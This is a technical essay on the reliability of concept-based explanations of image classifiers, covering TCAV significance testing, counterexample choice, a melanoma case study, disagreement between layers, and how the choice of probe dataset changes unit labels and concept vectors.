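Any two sets of images produce a concept vector, and any vector produces a score. The score also changes with the random images. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) point out in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that an investigator may get 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. Kim and colleagues therefore train the vector many times, typically 500, with a new batch of random images each time. They use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, halving the significance threshold as a Bonferroni correction for two hypotheses, and discard concepts that fail the test.

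In one layer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, the concept "dotted" got a high score for zebras. The test eliminated the concept vectors in that layer, and "striped" was the most important concept in every layer that passed.

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, use a slightly different test. They train 30 vectors per concept, as well as vectors that separate one set of random images from another. The average score of these random vectors is the null, and a concept passes if its own average score differs from it with a p-value below 0.01. The null is often close to 0.5, but measuring it avoids assuming this.

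Passing either test means that the concept images give a more consistent result than random images would, but not that the vector represents the concept the investigator named. Every run uses the same concept images and changes only the random ones. If most of the striped photographs show animals, all 500 vectors will point partly towards animals, and this will count as consistency in the test.

With many runs, a tiny effect can also pass the test. Suppose the average score is 0.52, with a standard deviation of 0.15. With 30 runs, the t-statistic is 0.7 and the concept fails. With 500 runs, it is 3.0 and the concept passes, although the average is still only 0.02 above the neutral score of 0.5.

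The test is almost meaningless at some layers. If no non-linear step follows a layer, the gradient is the same for every image, so a concept vector's derivative always has the same sign and its score is exactly 0 or 1. A concept with a very weak effect can then score 1 in every run. For this reason, Nicolson and colleagues leave each network's last convolutional layer out of their main experiments.

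Sorting other images by how closely their activations align with a vector can show what the vector represents. Kim and colleagues trained a vector on pictures of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The top three showed pinstripes, probably because the executives wore suits and ties, a link that a significance test would not have revealed.

### How counterexamples become part of the meaning

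The simplest way to compute a concept vector shows why the choice of counterexamples matters. It takes the average activations of the concept images, $\mu_C$, and subtracts the average activations of the counterexamples, $\mu_N$:

$$v = \mu_C - \mu_N$$

Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) show in *Concept activation vectors* that when the concept set $C$ and the counterexample set $N$ are the same size, ridge regression, a common linear classifier, with a strong penalty on large weights gives almost the same direction as the difference between the sets' mean activations, $\mu_C - \mu_N$. Replacing $N$ with another set $N'$ changes this difference by $\mu_N - \mu_{N'}$, whatever the concept is.

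Suppose one activation responds to stripes and another to fur, and the striped photographs mostly show zebras and tigers, with average activations of $(0.9, 0.8)$. If the counterexamples are random photographs that average $(0.1, 0.2)$, subtracting the averages gives a concept vector of $(0.8, 0.6)$, which points towards fur almost as much as towards stripes. If they are leopards and cheetahs that average $(0.1, 0.8)$, the vector is $(0.8, 0)$ and has no fur component.

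Suppose the score for the class "barber pole" rises with stripes and falls with fur, with gradient $(0.5, -1)$. The derivative is $0.4 - 0.6 = -0.2$ for the first vector and $0.4$ for the second. So stripes appear to count against barber poles when the counterexamples are random and in favour of them when the counterexamples are spotted cats, even though the model and the striped photographs are the same.

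Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues call the choice of counterexamples "rather arbitrary" and note that earlier work largely overlooked it. They also built an attack that manipulates a concept vector to raise or lower the scores of chosen classes. The attack works directly on activations, so it shows the worst case rather than what an honest investigator would typically get.

Kim and colleagues already offered an alternative to random images, which they call relative TCAV. Vectors for related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often point in similar directions, so they train the classifier to separate one concept from the other. With several textures, the counterexamples for "striped" are the images of the other textures. Many of their results use relative TCAV, including those for stripes and zebras. A high TCAV score in those results means that the model's zebra score rises when the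 activations become more striped and less like the other textures.

A relative score cannot show that two rival concepts both matter, because swapping the two image sets reverses the vector and changes the sign of every derivative. If "striped against dotted" scores 0.70, "dotted against striped" scores 0.30, provided no derivative is exactly zero. The two scores add up to 1 even if the class depends heavily on both textures, or on neither.

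*ConEx* (2026), which finds a class's concepts automatically, also uses images of the other concepts as counterexamples and computes each concept's vector as the difference between the two averages. Each vector therefore depends on the whole list of concepts, so adding one concept changes all the other vectors. CLIP-Dissect's probabilities depend on the whole word list in a similar way.

If the suspected concept is a shortcut, such as the hospital markings in the X-ray example, the counterexamples can come from the same class, so that pneumonia images with the markings are compared with pneumonia images without them. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains that if both sets represent the class well, the signs of disease appear equally in both and should not affect the vector. This comparison requires enough images of the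 class without the shortcut, which may be hard to find if nearly all of them have it.

Some datasets also label images in which a concept is absent. Using these images as counterexamples changes the meaning of a concept that has several forms. One example is streaks, a pattern that dermatologists look for in skin lesions and classify as regular or irregular.

| Counterexamples for "irregular streaks" | What distinguishes the two sets |
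|---|---|
| random skin images | anything typical of the images with irregular streaks, including the streaks |
| images with regular streaks | mainly the irregularity |
| images labelled as having no streaks | the presence of streaks, as well as their irregularity |

### The melanoma experiment

Nicolson and colleagues tried two of these options on a model that detects melanoma. They started with a ResNet-50 pretrained on everyday photographs and trained it further on ISIC 2019, a collection of skin lesion images. It reached an area under the curve of 0.91 on validation images, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The concepts came from another skin dataset, derm7pt, in which experts had labelled 12 clinical concepts. They labelled each medical pattern as typical or regular, atypical or irregular, or absent.

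Three added concepts have nothing to do with the disease but could mislead the model: a ruler in the picture, dark corners from a round aperture, and dark borders. Each concept had 70 images and 30 vectors trained with different random seeds.

| Concepts and counterexamples | Held-out accuracy of the classifiers |
|---|---|
| medical concepts against random images | 50–65% |
| medical concepts against images labelled "absent" | 60–75% |
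| rulers, dark corners and dark borders | 80–90% |

With random counterexamples, some classifiers did no better than guessing. Using "absent" images as counterexamples helped, but the medical concepts were still much harder to separate than the rulers and dark edges. Nicolson and colleagues think this is because rulers and dark edges are visually simpler.

The TCAV scores for the medical concepts, however, barely depended on the counterexamples. With both sets, many scores were consistent across layers, and the atypical and irregular patterns scored high for malignant lesions, as a dermatologist would expect. Someone who saw only the scores would probably conclude that the model reasons like a doctor and that the choice of counterexamples does not matter.

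The vectors had changed, though. Nicolson and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between pairs of vectors, which is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. With "absent" counterexamples, vectors for opposite concepts were often the most similar to each other. The vector for regular vascular structures (visible blood vessels) had a similarity of 0.11 with the vector for irregular ones and zero or less with all the others. This pattern disappeared with random counterexamples.

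They suspect that the shared counterexamples caused it, and the subtraction formula supports this. The two vectors are $\mu_{\text{regular}} - \mu_{\text{absent}}$ and $\mu_{\text{irregular}} - \mu_{\text{absent}}$, so both point away from $\mu_{\text{absent}}$. If the three averages were equally far from one another, the angle between the vectors would be 60 degrees and their cosine similarity would be 0.5, even though regular and irregular vessels are no more alike than either is to no vessels. Using random images gives every concept the same counterexamples, so opposite concepts would not stand out from other pairs.

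Both vectors may therefore mostly represent visible blood vessels, regular or not. If so, a high score for "irregular vascular structures" would show that the model responds to vessels, but not whether it distinguishes dangerous patterns from harmless ones. Relative TCAV, with regular vessels as counterexamples for irregular ones, would test that distinction more directly.

Nicolson and colleagues conclude that neither set of medical vectors can produce meaningful TCAV scores. The evidence for this is strong for the vectors trained with random counterexamples, because a vector from a classifier at or near chance cannot represent much. It is weaker for those trained with "absent" counterexamples. A similarity of 0.11 is small, but the classifiers learned something that carried over to new images. Still, the burden of proof is on anyone who relies on the label, and nothing in the experiment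 shows that these vectors distinguish regular from irregular patterns.

Surprisingly, vectors from near-chance classifiers still gave consistent scores, possibly because all 30 vectors use the same 70 concept images. Any accidental feature of those images, such as lighting or lesion size, affects all the vectors in the same way. This reuse also weakens the significance test. Checking the classifier's accuracy first would have revealed the problem, which the score and its significance do not show.

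The misleading concepts had accurate classifiers, but their concept images produced vectors that didn't fully match the intended concepts. When a layer outputs maps, its concept vector has a separate part for each position in the image, and the length of each part shows how much that position matters. For dark borders, the longest parts were at the top of the image, so the vector represented dark areas at the top more than dark borders in general.

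Nicolson and colleagues then randomly flipped the images horizontally and vertically and retrained the vectors. Accuracy improved and the scores became significant in more layers, but the vector for dark borders remained lopsided. They found weak evidence that the model is sensitive to dark corners. The scores for rulers contradicted each other across layers.

### When layers disagree

A TCAV score describes one layer, while the investigator usually wants to know about the whole model. Nicolson and colleagues show that a concept vector in one layer almost never has an exact counterpart in the next, meaning a vector that would have the same effect on the model's output when added to the activations. The usual non-linear step in these networks replaces negative activations with zero. If an activation rises by 1 before this step, the step's output also rises by 1 when the activation starts at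 2, but stays at 0 when it starts at $-3$. No fixed vector added after the step can match both changes.

More generally, they prove that a concept vector has an exact counterpart in another layer only if the mapping between the layers is the sum of a linear function and a function whose output stays the same when the concept vector is added to its input. They also searched numerically for the best counterpart of "striped" vectors in a ResNet-50 and still found a mismatch, though a smaller one than for ordinary concept vectors or random ones. They suggest that different layers represent different aspects of a concept. Images generated to match the "car" vectors showed box shapes for early layers and recognisable parts of cars for later layers.

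TCAV scores for the same concept and class sometimes disagree between layers. Nicolson and colleagues built a dataset called Elements, in which each image contains four coloured and textured shapes and each class is a combination such as "solid red squares". For that class, the concept "cross" had a positive influence in the fourth layer of a small network and a negative one in the fifth. The shape classifiers were more than 93% accurate in every layer tested, so low accuracy cannot explain the contradiction. In a ResNet-50 trained on everyday photographs, "striped" raised the scores for tiger and leopard in the second-to-last block, but the classes were not sensitive to it in earlier layers. The concept classifiers were more than 96% accurate in all of these layers.

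To measure how common this is, they counted the share $q$ of layers where a concept's score for a given class is above the null, and computed $|2(q - 0.5)|$. The result is 1 if all layers agree on the direction, 0.5 if a quarter disagree with the rest, and 0 if they split evenly.

| | Elements | ResNet-50 on photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Concept-class pairs | 690 | 96 |
| Average agreement | 0.841 | 0.868 |
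| Pairs at 0.5 or below | 23% | 14% |
| Pairs at 0 (even split) | 5.5% | 2.1% |

For roughly one pair in four or one in seven, at least a quarter of the layers gave the opposite direction. Most pairs agreed far better than chance. If the direction in each of eight layers were a coin flip, the average agreement would be 0.27 and about 93% of pairs would be at 0.5 or below. Some agreement is expected because neighbouring layers have similar activations. The 96 pairs cover only six classes and 16 concepts that the researchers picked, so the percentages are a rough guide to other models.

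Scores may be uninformative even when layers agree on a direction. *GCAV* (2025) reports that scores in GoogLeNet vary greatly from layer to layer, and that all the tested concepts had high scores for "zebra" in one late layer. The concepts could not all score 1 if their images served as counterexamples for one another, the image sets were equal in size, and each vector were a difference of averages. The vectors would then add up to zero, and so would the derivatives along them for any image, so at least one concept would have a derivative of zero or less for each image. The choice of counterexamples therefore also affects how useful a layer appears to be.

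*GCAV* proposes combining the vectors from all layers into one global vector, which made the scores much steadier. Steadier scores are easier to report but not necessarily more correct. If the layers represent different aspects of a concept, a combined vector hides differences that the investigator may need to see.

The best layer depends on the concept, so it is difficult to choose one in advance. Kim and colleagues found that classifiers for colours were accurate throughout the network, while those for objects and people improved in later layers. In their main experiments, Nicolson and colleagues keep only layers where the classifiers reach at least 90% accuracy, and they recommend testing several layers.

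Neither rule resolves the conflicting results for rulers in the melanoma model. The score for "ruler" was above the null in layer 3.4, which suggests that a ruler makes a diagnosis of melanoma more likely, and below it in layer 4.2, which suggests that a ruler makes it less likely. The classifiers' accuracies differed by less than one percentage point, which gives no reason to prefer either layer.

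There may be another reason to distrust layer 4.2. It is the last convolutional layer of a standard ResNet-50, and Nicolson and colleagues left that layer out of their other experiments because no non-linear step follows it. Unless the melanoma model has a different final stage, each of the 30 ruler vectors scored exactly 0 or 1 there, so their average is only the fraction that scored 1.

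## How explanations change with the probe dataset

Switching to another probe dataset changes the concept images, the counterexamples, the vocabulary and the base rates all at once. Ramaswamy and colleagues measured the combined effect by explaining one network twice, first with ADE20k and then with Pascal. They also studied whether models can learn the concepts and whether people can recognise them, but the dataset comparison doesn't depend on either answer.

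The network is a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, trained on the Places365 scene photographs to recognise 365 types of place. The two probe datasets, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images), are both parts of Broden. Ramaswamy and colleagues used 60% of each to build the explanations and kept the rest for tuning and testing. They tried three methods: a regression on concept labels, Network Dissection, and the concept vectors used in TCAV.

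### Explaining a class as a list of concepts

The regression ignores the inside of the network. It uses only the class that the network predicts for each image and the concepts that human annotators marked in it. For each class $k$, it estimates the probability that the network predicts $k$:

$$p_k(x) = \sigma\Big(\beta_0 + \sum_{c} \beta_c\, z_c(x)\Big)$$

Here $z_c(x)$ is 1 if image $x$ contains concept $c$ and 0 otherwise, and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Training adds a penalty proportional to $\sum_c |\beta_c|$, which pushes most weights to zero. The concepts with the largest remaining weights are the explanation of the class.

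| Class | Top concepts with ADE20k | Top concepts with Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |
| legislative chamber | seat, chair, pedestal, flag, witness stand | microphone, book, paper |

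Ramaswamy and colleagues show the lists for ten randomly chosen classes. The two lists share exactly one concept for eight of the classes and none for the other two, hockey arena and legislative chamber.

The weights come from few images, on average about 32 for each of the 365 classes in the ADE20k training set and about 17 in the Pascal training set. Some classes must have far fewer in Pascal, because its images were not chosen to cover types of place. If the network classifies only a handful of Pascal images as hockey arenas, "plaything" and "road" may appear in the explanation only because those images happen to contain them.

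How often a concept appears in the probe dataset also affects whether the explanation includes it. Dogs appear in about 100 ADE20k images (0.5%) and about 1,200 Pascal images (12.0%). A concept that appears in few images can improve the fit only a little, so the penalty tends to remove it. The absence of "dog" from the ADE20k list for corn fields is therefore weak evidence that dogs don't affect the prediction. Because the regression finds correlations, the Pascal list is also weak evidence that dogs do affect it. Perhaps many of the Pascal images that the network classifies as corn fields show a dog in a field.

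The pictures also differ in ways that base rates do not capture. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal lying on a bed, with little of the room visible, while ADE20k's show whole bedrooms. Pascal's tree farm pictures contain people, unlike ADE20k's.

The study does not compare two random halves of the same dataset. Wenkmann and Garreau found that randomly resampling a single dataset already changes concept vectors and their scores, so without this comparison it is hard to know how much of the disagreement comes from the difference between ADE20k and Pascal.

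### Unit labels

For Network Dissection, Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the labels of the 123 units in the network's next-to-last layer that passed the 0.04 cut-off on both collections. They excluded units that received a label from only one collection, so the count leaves out one way an explanation can change.

Ramaswamy and colleagues report in the main text that 60 of the 123 units received very different labels, but their appendix lists 69. They do not explain the difference, but both counts depend on a judgement about which labels are similar. They treat "runway" and "airplane" as similar, for example, but include two units that changed from "car" to "bus" among the 69. By either count, about half of the units received very different labels.

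| Unit | ADE20k label | IoU on ADE20k | IoU on Pascal | Pascal label | IoU on ADE20k | IoU on Pascal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 257 | tent | 0.042 | 0.005 | bus | 0.000 | 0.279 |
| 185 | chair | 0.077 | 0.011 | horse | 0.014 | 0.153 |
| 239 | pool table | 0.069 | 0.000 | horse | 0.011 | 0.171 |
| 446 | pool table | 0.193 | 0.006 | TV monitor | 0.000 | 0.086 |

Weak labels changed more often than strong ones. Of the 69 units that changed, 50 had an IoU below 0.1 on both collections. Only three of the 123 units reached 0.1 on both, and all three kept their label (car, water and sofa). Three units are too few to establish a rule, but a high IoU on two collections seems to be much better evidence for a label than a high IoU on one. Unit 446, for example, reached 0.193 for "pool table" on ADE20k, one of the highest scores in the study, but only 0.006 on Pascal.

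A unit could respond to several concepts, in which case both labels might be correct. To test this, Ramaswamy and colleagues computed the IoU of both labels on both collections for all 69 units. The label from one collection also passed the cut-off on the other for only seven units. They conclude that units responding to several concepts do not explain the changes.

Their table makes this conclusion less certain. For 40 of the 69 units, the Pascal label has an IoU of exactly zero on ADE20k. In 18 of these 40 cases the label is "bus", "airplane" or "train", which ADE20k calls "autobus", "plane" and "railroad train". These zeros probably occur because the word is missing from ADE20k's labels, not because the unit fails to respond to the object. For unit 257, the table gives no score for "autobus". It can't have been higher than 0.042, the score of the top label, "tent", but it could have been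 just above the cut-off. Merging synonyms before scoring would settle such cases without new images.

In Network Dissection, a unit's response to one concept can also hide its response to another. A unit is active on 0.5% of positions in any collection, so if it responds more strongly to horses than to chairs, most of that 0.5% will fall on horses in a collection with many horses. Unit 185 could be such a unit. It would then qualify as a "chair" unit in one collection and a "horse" unit in the other, but never as both in the same collection, although it responds to both. The check would wrongly count it as having one meaning.

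### How base rates change a label

The same competition explains how a unit that detects buses could get the label "tent". Suppose a collection has 10 million pixels, so the unit is active on 50,000 of them, and it responds most strongly to buses.

| | Many buses | Few buses |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels that show a bus | 150,000 | 2,000 |
| Active pixels on a bus | 40,000 | 2,000 |
| IoU for "bus" | 0.25 | 0.04 |
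| Pixels that show a tent | 0 | 70,000 |
| Active pixels on a tent | 0 | 5,000 |
| IoU for "tent" | 0 | 0.043 |

In the collection with few buses, the unit is active on every bus pixel and on only 7% of the tent pixels. It still gets the label "tent", because the IoU for "bus" equals the cut-off but does not exceed it. The procedure sets the unit's threshold separately for each collection, so that 0.5% of positions are active. When the object the unit prefers is rare, the threshold falls to reach 0.5%, and the unit's weaker responses determine the label.

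These numbers are invented, but the published scores show the same kind of effect for units whose label did not change. Unit 438 scored 0.045 for "plane" on ADE20k and 0.235 for "airplane" on Pascal. Unit 37 scored 0.043 for "boat" on ADE20k and 0.213 on Pascal. Since the units are the same, the five-fold differences must come from the images and their annotations. Someone who saw only the ADE20k scores would call both units marginal.

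Base rates can't explain every change in score. Chairs appear in 16.7% of ADE20k images and 13.5% of Pascal images, yet unit 185's score for "chair" fell from 0.077 to 0.011. Chairs may take up less of each picture in Pascal, which could lower the score because IoU counts pixels, while base rates count images. Horses could also have displaced chairs, as described above. Telling these explanations apart would require each concept's share of pixels as well as its share of images, and the unit's average activation on each concept.

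### What a low cosine shows

For the third method, Ramaswamy and colleagues used logistic regression to train concept vectors on the activations of the next-to-last layer. They selected 32 concepts that are reasonably common in both ADE20k and Pascal, which leaves out "dog", present in 0.5% of ADE20k images. For each concept, they trained one vector on each dataset and measured the cosine similarity of the two.

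The vectors predicted the concepts well on held-out images from their own collection, with an average area under the curve of 92.0% for ADE20k and 88.1% for Pascal. Yet the ADE20k and Pascal vectors for the same concept were almost perpendicular.

| Concept | AUC on ADE20k | AUC on Pascal | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ceiling | 96.6 | 93.0 | 0.267 |
| person | 92.2 | 92.1 | 0.253 |
| chair | 90.5 | 89.6 | 0.034 |
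| sofa | 95.9 | 91.2 | −0.009 |
| rock | 92.6 | 82.8 | −0.024 |

The average cosine is 0.078 in the main text and 0.087 in the table. The 32 published values have a mean of 0.087 and a median of 0.078, so the text probably gives the median. Either number corresponds to an angle of about 85 degrees, so the vectors have little in common. They are still more similar than random directions, whose cosines in the layer's 512 dimensions typically fall within about 0.04 of zero. Of the 32 pairs, 29 have a positive cosine, when about half would for random directions.

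The network does not necessarily represent chairs differently in the two collections, because many different directions can separate the same images. Suppose a layer has two activations, $a_1 = z + u$ and $a_2 = v$. Here $z$ is 1 if the picture contains a chair, $u$ depends on how much of the picture shows a table, and $v$ depends on the brightness. Neither $u$ nor $v$ has anything to do with chairs.

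In one collection, tables appear mostly in bright pictures, so that $u = v$. A classifier can remove the effect of tables by subtracting the second activation, and the vector $(1, -1)$ recovers $z$ exactly. In the other collection, tables appear mostly in dark pictures, so that $u = -v$, and the vector $(1, 1)$ recovers $z$ exactly. Both classifiers are perfect, but the cosine similarity of their vectors is zero. The network still responds to chairs the same way in both collections, with a chair raising the first activation by 1 and leaving the second unchanged.

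Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, call signals like $u$ and $v$ distractors. To test how much distractors affect concept vectors, they added artificial concepts to images, such as a timestamp on a picture of a skin lesion. The difference between the activations for the same picture with and without the timestamp gives the concept's true direction. On three datasets and in all 13 convolutional layers of the VGG16 network, the vectors from a linear classifier separated the images better than the difference between the average activations did, but they were further from the true direction. A vector can therefore separate images accurately without pointing the right way. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) also warns that maximising separability tends to capture noise and unrelated features.

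Pahde and colleagues also found that classifier vectors depend on the scale of each activation and on how strongly large weights are penalized. Ramaswamy and colleagues chose the penalty strength by its performance on validation images, so the two vectors for a concept could have been trained with different penalties.

Subtracting the average activation of images without the concept from the average of images with it would remove some of these differences. In the toy example, this gives $(1, 0)$ for both collections, as long as tables and brightness are equally common in pictures with and without chairs. It would not remove the effect of things that often appear with the concept. If people lie on the beds in only one collection, only that collection's average for "bed" includes them. Nicolson and colleagues call a vector entangled with a second concept if images of that concept also score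 higher along it. A Pascal vector for "bed" might be entangled with "person" for this reason. A low cosine similarity between vectors from average activations would be better evidence that the two collections define the concept differently.

The cause of the low cosine makes little difference to TCAV, because the score uses whichever vector the investigator trained. Suppose the gradient of a class score in the toy example is $(0.2, 1)$. The derivative is $-0.8$ along $(1, -1)$ and $1.2$ along $(1, 1)$. Only a linear step follows the next-to-last layer, so the gradient is the same for every image, and the TCAV score would be 0 with one collection and 1 with the other. Ramaswamy and colleagues did not compute the scores for their two sets of vectors, so they show that such reversals could happen but not how often they do.

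Investigators could also test each vector on the other collection. A drop in accuracy would indicate that the vector will not reliably detect the concept in new pictures, which is usually what a user of the explanation wants to know. In the toy example, the vector $(1, -1)$ gives $z + 2u$ in the second collection, so tables would interfere with a classifier that was perfect in the first.

### Images from different hospitals

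A later study appears to contradict these results. In *Generalizability of Concept Knowledge in Machine Learning Using TCAV Scores*, Schwinghammer, Schmalwasser and colleagues trained 48 networks to recognise melanoma, using 16 designs on each of three collections of skin images. The collections differ in image-acquisition settings such as contrast and brightness. The researchers computed TCAV scores for eight concepts from a checklist that dermatologists use, and found that the scores hardly changed when measured on another collection.

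Schwinghammer and colleagues first combined the scores for groups of concepts, reversing scores that were expected to be low, so that 1 always meant agreement with the dermatologists. The median network's score differed between collections by 0.022 on average and 0.054 at most. Individual networks varied more, by up to 0.238. They conclude that TCAV needs no additional effort to cope with changes of this kind.

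But they trained all the concept vectors on one further dataset, derm7pt, and varied the images on which they measured the derivative (the $n$ images of the class in the TCAV formula). Ramaswamy and colleagues instead varied the images that define the concept. The two results are compatible, because a fixed vector can give steady scores even if other concept images would have produced a different vector.

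The scores may also be steady partly because Schwinghammer and colleagues took the activations from just after the last convolutional layer. If only a linear step follows that layer, replacing the class images cannot change the score. More layers would allow some variation, which the differences between individual networks suggest. Averaging over several concepts also hides changes, because a rise for one can cancel a fall for another.

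Their result supports the narrower conclusion that a vector trained on one set of images can be applied to lesion images from elsewhere without large changes in the score. It does not show whether the vector represents the concept in its label. In the melanoma experiment of Nicolson and colleagues, scores also stayed nearly the same when the counterexamples changed, even though the vectors changed.

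Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) found in *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features* that small corruptions of the probe images can also change unit labels. Differences in brightness and contrast are therefore a mild form of a more general problem.

### Testing a probe dataset before using it

Ramaswamy and colleagues propose a test of how well a probe dataset suits a network. The network's last layer computes the class scores as $W f(x) + b$, where $f(x)$ is the list of activations in the layer before it. The test keeps the earlier layers fixed and replaces $W$ and $b$ with new values learned from the probe images, using the original network's predictions as the correct answers. The accuracy is the share of images on which the new last layer makes the same prediction as the original network.

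The original $W$ and $b$ would give 100%, so any shortfall arises because the images do not contain enough information to recover what the network does.

| Network | Probe images | Agreement with the original |
|---|---|---|
| scene classifier | Pascal | 63.7% |
| scene classifier | ADE20k | 75.7% |
| bird classifier | CUB | 89.3% |

CUB is a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, labelled by species and by features such as wing colour. The bird classifier is a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts the features and then predicts the species from them. Its training images came from the same collection as the probe images, so a high result was expected.

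Ramaswamy and colleagues describe these numbers as upper bounds on how much of a network an explanation can cover. A concept-based explanation should do worse than the new last layer, because it can use only labelled concepts, while the layer can use every activation. An explanation based on Pascal that reproduced 60% of the scene classifier's predictions would be close to the upper bound, but one that reproduced 60% of the bird classifier's predictions would leave a lot unexplained.

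The bound is not mathematically strict. The new last layer has about 187,000 weights to learn from a few thousand images, so it may fit chance features of those images. A regression with a few dozen concepts has far fewer weights and could in principle agree with the network more often on new images.

Pascal also has about half as many images as ADE20k, which by itself would lower its accuracy. Cutting ADE20k down to 10,103 images and repeating the test would show how much of the 12-point gap comes from size rather than the kind of images. The 89.3% bird result involves a different network and fewer classes, so it is not a target for a scene classifier.

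Despite these problems the test is useful, mainly because it needs no concept labels. An investigator can run it on several unlabelled collections and pay annotators to label only the best one. The test is also quick. Ramaswamy and colleagues report that computing the activations took less than 15 minutes on a graphics card, and each linear model then took less than two minutes on an ordinary processor. The average over 365 classes can hide large differences, so it would make sense to calculate the agreement for each class separately. If a collection did well on bedrooms but badly on hockey arenas, an explanation of the hockey class would deserve little trust.

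The test measures whether the images cover what the network does, but it does not check the concept labels. A collection could score 90% and still have no label for hospital markings.

### Should the images resemble the training data?

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset with a distribution similar to that of the training data. They also warn that an explanation applies only to images like those that produced it. This is sensible advice for studying how a network normally behaves. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) similarly lists the need for carefully chosen data as one of the two main challenges of probing.

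Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that the advice is difficult to follow because few large collections have concept labels. Someone who did not build the network also may not know what its training images were. The retraining test helps a little because it requires only the network and some candidate images, but it can only rank collections the investigator already has.

Similarity to the training data does not guarantee a better label. By the retraining test, ADE20k resembles the training data, Places365, more than Pascal does. Yet for unit 257, ADE20k gives "tent" with an IoU of 0.042, while Pascal gives "bus" with 0.279. The Pascal label is much more convincing, probably because Pascal shows buses more often. For unit 446, "pool table" from ADE20k has more than twice the IoU of "TV monitor" from Pascal. Among the 69 units whose labels changed, the Pascal label had the higher IoU for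 39. A higher IoU is only an indication of a better label, since no one knows the correct labels for these units.

For an investigator who is looking for the cause of a failure, matching the training images can be a mistake. Suppose the training images of the X-ray model had hospital markings in 95% of the cases with lung opacity, and the unit responds to the markings alone. Take a probe set of 10,000 images in which 1,000 show opacity, 1,000 show markings, and the two overlap in a number of images that the investigator can control:

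| Images with both | IoU of the unit with "markings" | IoU of the unit with "opacity" |
|---|---|---|
| 950, as in the training images | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 100, as if the two were unrelated | 1.00 | 0.05 |

On the matching probe set, which contains the same correlation that misled the model, "opacity" scores 0.90. If the concept list has no entry for markings, this score gives the investigator no reason to doubt the label. On the other probe set, "opacity" scores only 0.05, which shows that it describes the unit poorly, even though the correct word is still missing from the list.

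Rare inputs cause a similar problem, because Network Dissection cannot assign a concept that fills less than 0.02% of the pixels. If the images that trigger a failure make up less than that share of a probe set that matches the training data, an investigator has to add more of them, and the probe set then no longer matches the training data.

Nicolson and colleagues deliberately used an unrepresentative probe set. They collected Elements images with stripes only on the left and others with stripes only on the right, and used them to train vectors that depend on the stripes' position. Comparing these vectors' TCAV scores can show whether a network treats stripes on the two sides alike for a particular class.

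## Whether the concepts can be learned by the model and recognised by people

An explanation that attributes the prediction "bathroom" to toilets can be right only if the network can tell which pictures contain a toilet, and it helps only readers who can tell as well. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the first condition with simple classifiers and the second with 125 people. For the classifiers, they needed a score that treats common and rare concepts alike.

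### Normalized average precision

A classifier scores every image, and images that score above a cut-off count as detections. Recall is the share of images with the concept that the classifier detects, and precision is the share of its detections that contain the concept. The two terms swap meanings when scoring a unit's label, because there the aim is to predict the unit's activity. Average precision (AP) is the mean of the precision values measured as the cut-off is lowered to include each concept image in turn. It is 100% if every image with the concept ranks above every image without it.

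AP also depends on how many images contain the concept. Hoiem, Chodpathumwan and Dai (2012), in *Diagnosing Error in Object Detectors*, write precision at cut-off $c$ as

$$P(c) = \frac{R(c)\,N_j}{R(c)\,N_j + F(c)}$$

where $R(c)$ is the recall, $N_j$ is the number of examples of category $j$ and $F(c)$ is the number of false alarms. A larger $N_j$ raises the precision even if the recall and the false alarms stay the same. Their normalized precision replaces $N_j$ with one constant $N$ for all categories. Here are two invented classifiers that each find half of the images they should, with the same number of false alarms:

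| | Mirror | Canoe |
|---|---|---|
| Images with the concept, out of 10,000 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Correct detections | 500 | 25 |
| False alarms | 100 | 100 |
| Precision | 83% | 20% |
| Normalized precision with $N = 27$ | 12% | 12% |

The correction can be large. Hoiem and colleagues applied it to object detectors on a dataset with 4,528 people and 213 buses, using an $N$ of about 743. One detector's AP for people fell from 0.200 to 0.073, and its AP for buses rose from 0.513 to 0.612.

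Ramaswamy and colleagues set the base rate to that of the classes, so they score every concept as if it appeared in 1 of every 365 images for the scene classes, or 1 of every 200 for the bird species. A random ranking then scores about 0.3% for scenes and 0.5% for birds.

At such low base rates, even a fairly good classifier gets a low score. A classifier that finds half of the concept's images and wrongly flags 5% of the others has a normalized precision of 2.7% at the scene base rate. Its area under the curve would still be about 88% if its scores for images with and without the concept followed two equally wide bell curves. A low normalized AP is therefore compatible with the areas under the curve of around 90% that many concept vectors reached in the comparison of ADE20k and Pascal.

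### Concepts that are harder than their classes

To measure how learnable the concepts are, Ramaswamy and colleagues recorded the next-to-last-layer activations of a ResNet-18 for the probe images. The network had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. They then trained a linear classifier for each concept with more than 10 positive images. The scores for the classes came from the networks being explained.

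| Images | Median normalized AP of the concepts | Median normalized AP of the classes |
|---|---|---|
| Broden concepts, Places365 scene classes | 7.6% | 37.5% |
| CUB bird features, CUB bird species | 2.3% | 65.9% |

The medians leave open whether each class has a few easy concepts that explain it. To find out, they used a method called Interpretable Basis Decomposition, which splits a prediction into a weighted sum of concept vectors and a remainder. For ten randomly chosen scene classes, they compared the class with the five concepts that had the largest weights. Every class had at least one concept that was harder to learn than the class itself. Of the 50 concepts, 36 were harder. Five of the ten classes are shown here, with normalized AP in per cent:

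| Class | Five most important concepts |
|---|---|
| bathroom (43.3) | toilet (39.9), shower (18.8), countertop (12.6), bathtub (11.1), screen door (9.6) |
| kitchen (33.9) | work surface (24.8), stove (18.2), cabinet (10.3), refrigerator (8.8), doorframe (2.8) |
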